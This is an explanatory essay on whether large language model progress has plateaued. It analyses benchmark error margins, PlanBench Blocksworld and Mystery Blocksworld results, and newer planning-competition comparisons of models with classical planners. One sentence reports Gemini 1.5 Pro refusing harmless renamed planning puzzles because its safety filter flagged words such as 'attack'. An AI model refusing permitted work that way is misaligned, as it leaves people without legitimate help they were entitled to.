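# Has progress in large language models plateaued? The evidence from planning and browsing benchmarks

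## What the plateau claim says and how a benchmark could test it

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of it. Developers build one in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns from an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. In post-training, the developer refines the model, for example with human ratings or with problems whose answers a program can check. A frontier model is one of the most capable models available at a given date, as OpenAI's GPT-4 was in the spring of 2023. Researchers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

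Since late 2024, journalists, academics and a few of the field's pioneers have argued that large language models have stopped improving, or nearly so. People usually call this a "plateau" or a "wall", but they often mean quite different things by those words.

### Four claims under one word

The simplest version of the plateau claim, the flat-score claim, is that the best scores no longer rise. The slowdown claim is weaker and holds that scores still rise, but more slowly than before. The pretraining claim is that larger models and more training text no longer bring worthwhile gains, whatever other methods may achieve. The usefulness claim is that scores are rising but the models aren't becoming more useful to the people who work with them.

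One can accept some of these claims and reject others. In November 2026, a panel of twelve experts led by the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge published the third report of AI100, a Stanford study that reviews the field every five years. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) says the panel thinks that scaling is running short of good new data and that computing power for frontier models costs too much. The panel adds that AI "is not yet paying its way", since neither macroeconomic data nor companies' returns show its effect. It therefore supports the pretraining claim and something close to the usefulness claim. But *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026) also lists among the panel's takeaways the judgement that the pace of the past five years was unprecedented. In April, the same Stanford institute had published its yearly survey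 of AI data, *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026), which reports that frontier models gained 30 percentage points in a single year on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Accurate quotations from the two publications could therefore support opposite headlines about whether AI is reaching its limits.

A benchmark can directly test the claim that scores have stopped rising if higher scores are still possible and older and newer models took the test under the same conditions. Strictly defined, a plateau is a period in which newer models do not outscore older ones by more than measurement error on a test that still has room for improvement. A benchmark can also test the claim that progress has slowed, but only with results from several dates and a scale for comparing gains.

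Public scores cannot settle the pretraining claim. Testing it would require models that differ only in the amount of pretraining, but a new release usually also differs from the last one in post-training, and often in how long it works on each answer. Outsiders cannot easily separate these causes because the largest developers increasingly withhold training code, dataset sizes and parameter counts, as Lynch (2026) reports in *Inside the AI Index*. Rising scores therefore do not refute the pretraining claim, since they could come from the other changes.

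More benchmark scores do not help test the usefulness claim either, because its proponents already accept the scores. The evidence has to come from actual work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that scores might not reflect performance in real jobs because benchmark builders need tasks that a machine can mark as success or failure, which favors clearly defined problems over messy ones. Tests with many steps probably narrow that gap but do not close it.

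### From shrinking pretraining gains to GPT-5

The pretraining claim was the first to attract wide attention. It challenged the scaling laws, the observation that models improve as developers add size, data and computing power, which OpenAI researchers documented in 2020. In November 2024 several news organisations reported, within days of one another, that these improvements were shrinking. Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* collects their reports. OpenAI employees had told The Information that Orion, the company's next large model, improved on its predecessors by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and that it might not be better than its predecessors at coding. Bloomberg's article, available from NDTV as *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Are Struggling to Build More Advanced AI*, added two more cases. A coming version of Google's Gemini had fallen short of the company's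 expectations, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus beat the older version on evaluations, but by less than it should have given its size and cost.

The claims about particular models came from anonymous sources, and nobody published the scores in question. By most of these accounts, the new models were better, but not by enough to justify their cost. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early advocate of scaling, made the most direct statement on the record. He told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued (Hu and Tong, 2024, *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI*).

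By then developers had begun to try other approaches. OpenAI had just released o1, an early reasoning model. Developers train such models, largely by reinforcement learning (rewarding the attempts that succeed), to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. Much of the extra computing power is used while the model is answering, which engineers call test-time compute. Noam Brown, who worked on o1, said that letting a poker bot think for 20 seconds in a hand had helped it as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. But his comparison concerns poker, and he was an employee of the company selling o1. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote, "There is no wall". Dario Amodei, his counterpart at Anthropic, called the scaling laws "empirical regularities" and said that he would bet on them but was not certain.

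The second wave of claims followed the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. One early example is the University of Edinburgh's article *GPT-5: has AI just plateaued?*. Its argument is based largely on GPT-5's router, which selects the model and the amount of effort used for each question. The article presents the router as a possible admission that language models cannot improve much further. This is weak evidence, because a company with rapidly improving models would also want to spend less on easy questions.

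Cal Newport makes a fuller case for a plateau in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* He argues that GPT-3 and GPT-4 owed their leaps to larger pretraining, and that companies turned to post-training when this stopped working so well. He compares post-training to souping up a car that is already built. In his account, it raised scores on particular benchmarks without the earlier leaps in practical ability. He quotes the critic Gary Marcus, who did not hear many companies say that 2025 models were a lot more useful to them than 2024 models. Newport's argument is therefore about pretraining and usefulness, although his title suggests flat scores.

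The replies were mostly about the baseline used to judge GPT-5. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* objects that reviewers compared GPT-5 with rivals a few months old, whereas they remembered GPT-4 beside much older technology. On one composite of leading benchmarks, GPT-4 scored 25 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 69, and at least 136 newer models had overtaken GPT-4. Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* that OpenAI had released much of the progress in between under other names, especially o1 and its successor o3. He also quotes Altman's explanation for the modest step, which was that OpenAI could have built another giant model but lacked the chips to serve everyone who would have wanted it, so it aimed for a model that was cheaper to run.

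In their replies, Obsolete allows for a relative slowdown, and Mowshowitz agrees that the step from o3 to GPT-5 was much smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. By the numbers they give, the flat-score claim was false in August 2025. Those numbers don't refute the pretraining claim and even support it slightly, since much of the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 had already come from reasoning models.

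### Two tests with many dependent steps

Tasks in which each step depends on the previous one are a natural place to look for a plateau. In 2024, Platformer listed multi-step reasoning among the models' weaknesses. In April 2026, Lynch still listed "managing multiple-step planning" as a weakness, although success on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, had risen from 20% to 77.3% in about a year.

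PlanBench, introduced in 2022, consists of planning problems in small formal worlds, such as a table with stacks of blocks. The model must give a sequence of permitted moves that reaches a stated goal. A program checks the plan, and one illegal move invalidates it. BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in 2025, consists of questions whose short answers are easy to verify but hard to find on the web. A model usually has to run many searches and combine clues from several pages to answer one.

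An agent is a language model that acts over many turns. It uses a tool such as a browser, sees the result, and continues. BrowseComp is an agentic benchmark because it needs an agent. In the standard form of PlanBench, the model reads the problem and returns the complete plan in one reply, without using tools or seeing the effects of its moves. PlanBench therefore tests multi-step planning but is not agentic in the strict sense, and a good score on it does not prove that a model can recover from a surprise halfway through a task.

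An agent's score depends partly on its harness, the software around the model in a test, which includes its tools, prompts, memory handling and limits. Tools can matter even in mathematics. Obsolete cites OpenAI's own figures for GPT-5 Pro on a set of difficult problems, which show a score of nearly 97% without tools and 100% with them. One of the limits is the token budget, the amount of text the model may read and write while working on a task (a token is a word or a piece of one). A browsing agent whose budget runs out after ten pages will miss an answer on the fortieth, however able the model is. If a developer releases a new model and doubles the budget at the same time, nobody can tell from the score alone which change produced the gain.

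Contamination can also raise a score and so hide a real plateau. It occurs when test questions or answers appear in a model's training data or in the pages it can search during the test. For example, if someone posts a BrowseComp question and its answer on a forum, a browsing model can copy the answer. Stanford HAI notes that in 2025 critics accused Meta of training its Llama 4 model on benchmark data, which the company disputed.

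### How large a gain has to be

A benchmark score is an estimate, because a different set of questions would have given a somewhat different number. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample from all the questions of that kind that its makers might have written. If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

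SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

An interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score covers the true value about 95% of the time. For the difference between model A and model B the standard error is

SE(A − B) = √( SE(A)² + SE(B)² )

Suppose a test has 500 questions, and the best model scored 60% last year and 64% this year. The standard errors of the two scores are 2.2 and 2.1 points, and the standard error of the difference is 3.1. The 95% interval for the gain therefore runs from about −2 to +10 points. These results are consistent with both no progress and a gain of ten points, so they don't establish a plateau. With 2,000 questions, the same scores would give an interval from 1 to 7 points, which excludes zero. Measuring over a longer period also helps. If the score on the 500 questions rises by four points a year for three years, the total gain of 12 points is about twice its margin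 of error, even though no single year's gain could be distinguished from zero.

Comparing the two models question by question is more precise, because a question that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. If their results correlate at 0.5, the standard error in the example falls from 3.1 to 2.2 points under Miller's formula for paired scores, though the four-point gain is still slightly smaller than the margin of error. This comparison requires each model's result on every question, which a headline score does not provide. Having the models answer each question more than once also helps. In Miller's worked case, two answers per question instead of one cut the variance by a third, but no number of repeats cuts it by more than two thirds, because the variance from the choice of questions remains. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*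 (2025) gives a standard error of 4 points at a score of 50%, and of 1 to 2 points for a comparison that pairs results by question and averages repeated answers.

The errors are often larger than the simple formula suggests, because it assumes independent questions and many tests contain related ones. On a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. The same mistake is possible on a planning test that repeats one problem in several wordings. According to *evalci* (2026), two runs of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations understate their standard errors by 40 to 60%. Standard errors also don't account for contamination, a changed harness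 or a wrong answer key.

### Why a flat line near the top is uninformative

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close together, usually near the top, that it no longer separates them. The ceiling, or highest score a model can reach, may be below 100% because some questions are faulty or unanswerable. If the answer key is wrong for 3 questions in 100, a flawless model scores about 97%. Stanford HAI gives rates of invalid questions from 2% to 42% on nine widely used tests. The upper figure needs some care because the chart behind it plots "Precision@50", which ordinarily means the share of questions that are actually invalid among the fifty that a method ranks as most suspect. That share can be far higher than the rate in the whole test.

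Suppose the best model scores 95% on a test of 500 questions. By the formulas above, a newer model would have to gain about 2.4 points, almost half of the remaining errors, for the difference to exceed the margin. If the ceiling is 97%, only two points are left. No model could then show a significant gain in that comparison, and the line would stay flat even if ability had improved greatly.

Something like this happened in the argument over GPT-5. Alex Wilkins wrote in New Scientist that on many benchmarks the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. When Obsolete asked which benchmarks he meant, he named MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and HumanEval. On MMLU, GPT-3 scored 44%, GPT-4 86%, and GPT-5 a few points more. On HumanEval, GPT-3 scored 0%, GPT-4 67%, and GPT-5 93.4%. But GPT-4's scores left only 14 points to gain on MMLU and 33 on HumanEval, so GPT-5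 could not have matched the earlier gains of 42 and 67 points. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software repairs with plenty of room for improvement, the late-2023 model GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.8% of the problems and GPT-5 solved 65%.

The choice of scale matters too, and the slowdown claim is more sensitive to it than the flat-score claim. The HumanEval gain shrank from 67 points between GPT-3 and GPT-4 to 26 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5. But the proportional reduction in failures grew, since GPT-4 cut the share of unsolved problems to a third of GPT-3's and GPT-5 cut it to a fifth of GPT-4's. Neither measure is inherently the right one. Obsolete itself concedes a slowdown, based on time horizons estimated by the evaluation group METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes at a stated success rate, here 50%. The horizon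 rose 33-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4, from nine seconds to five minutes, and then 27-fold to two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. However, the first rise took 34 months and the second took 29. The doubling time was therefore 6.7 months before GPT-4 and 6.1 months after it, so these rough estimates show no slowdown.

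## PlanBench from 2022 to 2024: slow gains, then a jump

Most early claims that language models could plan rested on everyday tasks, where a model might recall steps it had read many times. In *PlanBench*, Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022) proposed a test to separate planning from recall. The group, at Arizona State University, took its problems from automated planning, an older branch of AI with its own competition and programs that solve such problems and check the solutions.

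### Problems that a program can write and check

A classical planning problem has an initial state, a goal and a set of actions. A state is a list of the facts that are true, such as "the red block is on the table" or "the hand is empty". The goal lists facts that must be true at the end. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the action can happen, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. Nothing happens by chance, and the planner knows every relevant fact from the start.

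Blocksworld, the best-known example, has a table, some blocks and one hand that can hold a single block. The hand can pick a block up from the table, put it down, stack it on another block or unstack it. The precondition for putting a block down is that the hand is holding it. Afterwards the block is on the table with nothing on top of it, the hand is empty, and the fact that the hand is holding the block is no longer true. In symbols, if a state s contains all the preconditions of an action a, performing the action leads to the state

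s′ = (s − del(a)) ∪ add(a)

where del(a) is the set of facts that the action makes false and add(a) is the set that it makes true. A plan is valid if the preconditions of each action hold when its turn comes and the last state contains every fact in the goal.

PlanBench generates its test items automatically by drawing random initial states and goals and writing them in PDDL, the formal language that planning researchers use. A translator turns the PDDL into English by filling in a template for each fact and action. The prompt explains the rules, usually shows one solved problem, and ends with a new one. The model has to put each action on its own line so that a parser can turn the reply back into PDDL. If the parser finds no plan, the answer counts as wrong. Otherwise, a program called VAL works through the plan from the initial state to check whether it is valid.

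The reference solutions come from Fast Downward, a classical planner, meaning a search program that finds plans from a formal description without using a language model. It solves all 600 of the benchmark's Blocksworld problems, so the highest possible score on that set is 100%, and readers don't have to allow for wrong answer keys.

The 600 problems involve three to five blocks and need between 2 and 16 steps. Another 285 problems come from a domain called Logistics, in which trucks carry packages within cities and airplanes carry them between cities. The designers built eight kinds of task and about 26,250 prompts from these two domains. Two of the tasks require a plan from scratch, and the designers describe the other six as tests of simpler, related skills. The table gives the Blocksworld scores that Valmeekam and colleagues published for two OpenAI models. Each prompt included one worked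 example of the task, or three for plan verification.

| Task | What the model must do | InstructGPT-3 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan generation | Find a valid plan | 41 of 600 | 206 of 600 |
| Cost-optimal planning | Find the cheapest plan | 35 of 600 | 198 of 600 |
| Plan verification | Judge a given plan and explain any fault | 72 of 600 | 352 of 600 |
| Reasoning about execution | Predict the state after given actions | 4 of 600 | 191 of 600 |
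| Replanning | Find a new plan after an unexpected change | 40 of 600 | 289 of 600 |
| Plan generalization | Extend a pattern from the example plan | 49 of 500 | 141 of 500 |
| Plan reuse | Use the first part of the example plan | 102 of 600 | 392 of 600 |
| Goal reformulation: reordered | Recognise the same goal in another order | 467 of 600 | 461 of 600 |
| Goal reformulation: shortened | Recognise part of the same goal | 467 of 600 | 522 of 600 |
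| Goal reformulation: completed | Recognise a fuller version of the goal | 363 of 600 | 348 of 600 |

The newer model did much better than the older one on every task that required working out something new. The older model kept up only on the goal reformulation tasks. In the reordered version of these tasks, the prompt already contains a correct plan for the same problem, so the model only has to copy it.

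### What the score leaves out

An example in the PlanBench paper makes clear what counts as a pass. Four blocks stand in two stacks, red on blue and yellow on orange, and the goal is to have orange on red. GPT-4 proposed six steps:

1. Unstack yellow from orange.
2. Put yellow on the table.
3. Unstack red from blue.
4. Put red on the table.
5. Pick up orange.
6. Stack orange on red.

VAL accepts this plan because each action is legal when it is taken and orange ends up on red. But steps 3 and 4 are unnecessary, because red had nothing on top of it from the start and the goal does not specify what red should sit on. Fast Downward's plan leaves red where it is and has four steps.

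In the cost-optimal task, the prompt adds that every action takes a minute and that the plan should take as little time as possible. For the same problem, GPT-4 returned the same six steps and correctly stated that they would take six minutes. This fails the task because four minutes are enough. Across the whole set, GPT-4 found 198 shortest possible plans in this task and 206 valid plans in the first one. The prompts differ, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but probably few of its valid plans were longer than necessary.

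Later evaluations mostly report only plan generation, so a rising score means more valid plans, but not necessarily shorter ones. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper, examines plan length separately and concludes that Gemini 3.0 Pro's Blocksworld plans are close to the shortest possible. DeepMind was studying its own model, but others can easily check plan length.

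Because a single illegal move invalidates a plan, a model's plans could also get closer to valid for a while without changing its score. To see whether this was hiding some ability, Valmeekam and colleagues rescored GPT-4's plans, ignoring the preconditions of actions, the facts that actions make false, or both. Many plans still failed under these easier rules.

In *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?*, Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal (2025) applied the PlanBench software to newer models and found something similar, with 58.3% of invalid plans breaking a rule at the first action. They have since added models from 2026, but their averages combine weak and strong models and include harder domains of their own. The 58.3% figure covers only invalid plans, so it doesn't measure how often the best models fail.

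### The same problems under other names

Blocksworld appears in many textbooks and papers, and words such as "stack" and "table" have many everyday associations. A model might therefore produce a good plan from familiar phrases without using the rules in the prompt. PlanBench tests for this with obfuscated versions, which replace the meaningful names with misleading words or random strings but keep the same logical structure.

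In the version with misleading words, called Mystery Blocksworld, picking up a block becomes "attack", putting it down "succumb", stacking it "overcome" and unstacking it "feast". Facts are renamed too, so "object a craves object b" means that block a is on block b, and "harmony" means that the hand is empty. The four-step solution to the example above becomes "feast d from c, succumb d, attack c, overcome c from a". The renaming doesn't affect a classical planner, because it never uses the meaning of a name.

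Replacing the names in the problems with misleading words cut GPT-4's score from 206 to 26 out of 600, and replacing them with random strings cut it to 12. InstructGPT-3's score fell from 41 to 14 and 6, respectively. The designers concluded that the models had probably been matching patterns in the ordinary version, since real reasoning should still work when the names change.

A milder explanation is that the misleading words interfere with a planning ability the model does have. In a later test, the group explained in the prompt what each Mystery term meant in terms of blocks and invited the model to translate. Language models are good at translation, so GPT-4 should have come close to its ordinary score if vocabulary had been the main obstacle, but it reached 10%. That result favors the designers' explanation, at least for GPT-4, though it does not show that all of its 206 successes came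 from recall.

### Ordinary models up to the summer of 2024

The group kept testing new models on the same 600 problems. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, September 2024) collects the results, both with one solved example in the prompt and with none. The table shows a selection, together with the first results for o1-preview, the early version of OpenAI's first reasoning model. The Mystery column gives the better result from the two prompts.

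| Model | Blocksworld, one example | Blocksworld, no example | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 206 | 210 | 26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 138 | 241 | 5 |
| GPT-4o | 170 | 213 | 5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 289 | 356 | 8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 346 | 329 | 19 |
| LLaMA 3.1 405B | 284 | 376 | 21 |
| o1-preview | not reported | 587 | 317 |

Within OpenAI's own series of ordinary models, these results meet the strict definition of a plateau. With one example in the prompt, GPT-4o scored 6 percentage points below GPT-4, slightly more than the margin of error of about 5. Without an example, the two were level. GPT-4 Turbo's best result was about 5 points above GPT-4's, just inside the margin. All three models left more than half of the problems unsolved, so the plateau is not due to a lack of room for improvement.

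Other companies' models did better, and the best of them, Meta's open model LLaMA 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the problems. InstructGPT-3 had solved 6.8% about two years earlier, so the gain was 56 points. Valmeekam and colleagues call progress on the benchmark surprisingly slow, which seems too harsh for the ordinary version of Blocksworld.

Calling this period a plateau is fair for the Mystery version, where no ordinary model reached 5%. GPT-4's 26 correct plans were still the best result more than a year after its release. When the prompt included no example, most models solved no problems. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro has no score because it refused to answer and its safety filter flagged the reply as possibly dangerous content, perhaps because of words such as "attack" and "pain".

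These results are also a reason not to read too much into small differences. LLaMA 3 70B solved 76 problems with an example in the prompt and 205 without one. Changing only the prompt moved its score by more than 20 points, which is larger than most of the gaps between neighbouring models.

### The jump with o1-preview

OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and the group tested it within a week. It solved 97.8% of ordinary Blocksworld problems and 52.8% of Mystery problems. Both gains are too large to be explained by sampling error.

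Mystery Blocksworld had been public for some time, so its vocabulary might have entered the training data. To check, the group made a new version in which every name was a random string. o1-preview solved 37.3% of these problems, while earlier models had scored close to zero on such versions. The drop from its 52.8% on Mystery Blocksworld may mean that the older vocabulary had leaked, but the prompts also had a new format, and long random strings may simply be harder to keep apart. Even if contamination explains the whole drop, o1-preview still solved more than a third of the randomized problems, which is evidence of an ability that ordinary models had lacked.

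*Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) extended the evaluation to Logistics a few weeks later. On 200 problems, o1-preview solved 94% in the ordinary version and 52% in an obfuscated one. The smaller and cheaper o1-mini, also a reasoning model, did much worse than o1-preview on Blocksworld, solving 56.6% of the ordinary problems, 19.1% of the Mystery problems and 3.5% of those with random strings.

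To test the limits of the new ability, the group generated 110 larger Blocksworld problems with 6 to 20 blocks, whose shortest solutions take 20 to 40 steps. Without obfuscation, o1-preview solved 23.6% of them, mostly those that needed fewer than 28 steps. Some of the failures may be due to a limit on the length of the model's reasoning text, which levelled off on harder problems. The group suspected that OpenAI had capped it in the preview version.

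The group also tested the model on unsolvable problems, which they made by adding a condition to 100 of the original problems that made the goal impossible, for example that block c should be on d while d is on c. The model correctly declared 27% unsolvable, returned an empty plan without explanation for 19%, and gave a full plan that could not work for the remaining 54%. With random strings it recognised only 16%, and it also wrongly called 11.5% of solvable problems impossible. Earlier models had almost never recognised an impossible problem, so 27% was an improvement, but it was still a poor result for uses that depend on recognising when something cannot be done, such as checking that an attacker has no route into a computer network.

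o1-preview did much better with feedback. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, a program checked each plan the model proposed for the 110 larger problems and returned criticism, and the model tried again. Within seven rounds the combined system solved 98.2% of the problems, so the single-reply score had understated what the model could do with a reliable checker. Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes through a cramped grid, remained difficult. The model solved 12.7% of 55 Sokoban problems alone and 43.6% with the checker, while LLaMA 3.1 405B alone solved none.

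### What the gain cost, and where it came from

The new scores were expensive. Valmeekam and colleagues paid $42.12 per 100 problems to use o1-preview, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4 and $0.65 for GPT-4o. Their o1 experiments cost nearly $1,900 in the first week. OpenAI charged for the model's hidden reasoning as well as its answers, and users could not control how much reasoning the model wrote.

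o1-preview was also much slower than Fast Downward. It took an average of 40 seconds for an ordinary Blocksworld problem, 83 for a Mystery problem and 111 for one with random strings. Fast Downward solved all of them on a personal computer, in an average of 0.265 seconds according to the first paper and 0.12 according to the second. This makes o1-preview between 150 and 340 times slower on ordinary Blocksworld. The group calls the difference "many orders of magnitude", although it is two to three, and argues that evaluations of reasoning models should consider efficiency, cost and guarantees of correctness.

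This comparison counts against o1-preview in practice, since nobody with a formal description of a Blocksworld problem has reason to pay a language model to solve it. It matters less to the question of a plateau. Fast Downward needs someone to write the problem in PDDL, whereas o1-preview accepted plain English, and the test is interesting because it shows whether a general system can do what a specialised one has done for years. The group replies that a cheap language model could translate the English into PDDL and leave the search to the planner.

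o1-preview also used far more computation per problem than earlier models, so better training alone does not explain the jump from 62.6% to 97.8%. But extra computation was not enough to produce comparable results from ordinary models. The same group had already found that prompting them to reason step by step was brittle and did not carry over well to larger problems.

OpenAI had not disclosed o1's design, but Valmeekam and colleagues guessed that it was built on a modified GPT-4o, with a further phase of reinforcement learning and a new procedure for answering. GPT-4o had solved 213 of the 600 problems. Ishay and Lee (2026) provide a clearer comparison in *LLMs as ASP Programmers*. They ran several models on 100 Mystery Blocksworld problems, three times each. DeepSeek's ordinary model, V3, solved 10.3%. The May 2025 version of R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, solved 79.7%, though it was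 trained from the same base as V3 and so had much the same pretraining.

A stall in one kind of model is therefore a poor guide to the frontier. By August 2024, Mystery scores had been near zero for two years, and an observer might reasonably have predicted another year of the same. Ordinary language models had indeed plateaued on these problems, and the plateau ended when developers changed the method. The evidence for the pretraining claim is mixed. The large gain came from something other than pretraining, as the claim implies, but model size still mattered on the ordinary problems. LLaMA 3.1 405B solved 376 of them and the smaller LLaMA 3 70B only 205, although the two also belong to different versions of the series.

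### How much room the original problems have left

Ordinary Blocksworld has been nearly useless for detecting progress since September 2024, because o1-preview solved 587 of the 600 problems. A newer model would have to solve about 596 before the difference exceeded the margin of error for two independent scores.

Models had more room to improve on Mystery Blocksworld, and they have since made much of that improvement. The best unaided score in Ishay and Lee's experiment was 83.7%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released in 2025. That is 31 points above o1-preview, a difference well beyond the margin of error even with only 100 problems. OpenAI's o4-mini reached 81.0%, but the sample is too small to distinguish its score from Gemini 2.5 Pro's or R1's. Contamination may account for part of the rise, since the Mystery vocabulary has been public for years.

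Ishay and Lee also let the models write a logic program describing the problem, which a separate solver used to find the plan. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 98.3% this way. It evidently stated the rules of the renamed world correctly in nearly every case, so most of its errors without the solver probably came from searching for a plan. The same method lowered o4-mini's score to 72.7%, because it was less reliable at writing the programs.

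Newer models may have closed most of the remaining gap, but the evidence is weaker. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash scored 97.0% on Mystery Blocksworld without tools, and 97.5% on obfuscated Logistics. In the same table, GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, scored 33.3% and 7.3%. Each figure comes from 50 problems and three runs. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, graded the answers by comparing them with a reference plan, so it could have rejected valid plans that differed from the reference or accepted invalid ones that resembled it.

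GPT-5.4 averaged about 28% over the study's four PlanBench sets, while GPT-5-mini, a smaller and older model, averaged 76.6%. A gap that large suggests the models were run with different settings, perhaps in how long each could reason before it answered, so GPT-5.4's low scores should not be taken as a decline. Without a rerun using VAL, neither column of this table is reliable evidence of progress or stagnation.

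Some smaller reasoning models still fail when the names are changed. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports results on 300 new puzzles of the same type. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs solved 81% of the ordinary puzzles and 8% of the renamed ones. QwQ-32B, which is the same size, did well on both, typically after writing 15,000 to 20,000 tokens of reasoning for a renamed puzzle. Whether a reasoning model can solve renamed puzzles therefore depends on how it was trained and how long it reasons.

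Researchers were still using the original Blocksworld and Mystery sets at the end of 2025, for example in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025). The sets remain useful for comparing small models and testing new methods, but a gain or a plateau among frontier models would now be visible only on harder problems. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) used newly generated problems of this kind to compare recent models with classical planners.

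## Fresh and harder planning problems, 2025 to 2026

The first version of Corrêa and colleagues' comparison, published in November 2025, covered three language models and one classical planner. A later revision adds newer models and compares them with three planners.

### New tasks from a planning competition

The tasks cover eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The group generated 45 new tasks for each domain, 360 in all, in the same size range as the competition's. The new Blocksworld tasks have between 5 and 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench. LAMA, the planner in the first version, found plans of up to 1,194 steps for Blocksworld and up to 1,438 for Miconic, where an elevator takes up to 470 passengers to their floors.

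Each model got one call per task and could not use tools. The prompt gave the rules and the problem in PDDL instead of English, along with solved examples from two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. The only limit on answer length was the provider's default. VAL checked each plan.

Because the tasks were new, models are unlikely to have seen their solutions in training. But the domains are old and well documented, so the group made a second version of every task, obfuscated with random strings.

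LAMA worked from the same PDDL files. It ran on one processor core with 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task, and stopped at the first valid plan. It might have solved more tasks with more time or memory, so a model that matches it does so only under those limits.

### From 20 solved tasks to 245

The table gives the totals from the revised version, each out of 360. Renaming does not affect a classical planner, so its two totals are the same.

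| System | Standard tasks solved | Obfuscated tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Best classical planner | 234 | 234 |

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and GPT-5 four months later. GPT-5 scored 51 percentage points higher, with a standard error of about 3, so sampling error cannot explain the difference. Unlike GPT-4.1, GPT-5 is a reasoning model, so the jump that o1-preview made on PlanBench happened again on new and much larger problems.

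The latest step is much harder to interpret. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 12 more standard tasks than Gemini 3 Pro, a gain of 3.3 points. If the two results are treated as independent samples, the gain has a standard error of about 3.5 points and a 95% interval of roughly −4 to +10, so on its own it doesn't establish either progress or a plateau. On the obfuscated tasks, the gain was 7.8 points with a standard error of 3.6, just outside the margin of error. Progress is clearer over the longer period from GPT-5 in August 2025 to Gemini 3.1 Pro in early 2026, when the best score among these models rose by 11 points on standard tasks and 22 on obfuscated ones, both well beyond the margin of error.

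A paired comparison would be sharper, because both Gemini models attempted the same 360 tasks. Tasks that both solved or both failed say nothing about which model is better. Let b be the number of tasks that only the newer model solved, c the number that only the older one solved, and n the total. The standard error of the gain is then

SE = √( b + c − (b − c)² / n ) / n

Here b − c is 12. If the newer model solved 24 tasks that the older one missed, and missed 12 that the older one solved, the standard error is 1.7 points and the gain of 3.3 just passes the usual threshold. If the numbers are 50 and 38, the standard error is 2.6 and the gain doesn't pass. The totals alone don't show which case is closer, but the tasks range from trivial to enormous, so the two models probably agreed on most of them, which would make the smaller error more likely.

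Even a paired comparison would not account for variation between runs of the same model. Gemini 2.5 Pro's totals were 155 and 146 in the first version of the study and 161 and 142 in the revision, which used a lower randomness setting. The totals shifted by four to six tasks though the model was the same, which is a reason for caution about a gain of 12.

Given the margin of error, Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 standard tasks over the best planner is too small to show that it is better, though the two are clearly close.

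### Where the planners still lead

In the first version, LAMA and GPT-5 had nearly identical totals, 204 and 205, but their scores differed greatly in individual domains, which have 45 tasks each.

| Domain | What the plan must do | LAMA | GPT-5 | GPT-5, obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Restack blocks | 28 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches, minding allergies | 18 | 38 | 33 |
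| Floortile | Have robots paint tiles in a pattern | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic | Deliver elevator passengers | 45 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers | Coordinate planetary rovers | 34 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes to marked places | 21 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts at a gate | 15 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport | Deliver packages by vehicle | 33 | 27 | 21 |

GPT-5's total depended on Childsnack and Spanner. In the other six domains, LAMA solved 171 of 270 tasks and GPT-5 solved 122. Spanner tasks have a simple solution: pick up enough spanners on the way to the gate. A model can probably find this method and repeat it for any number of spanners, while a planner has to search for a plan each time.

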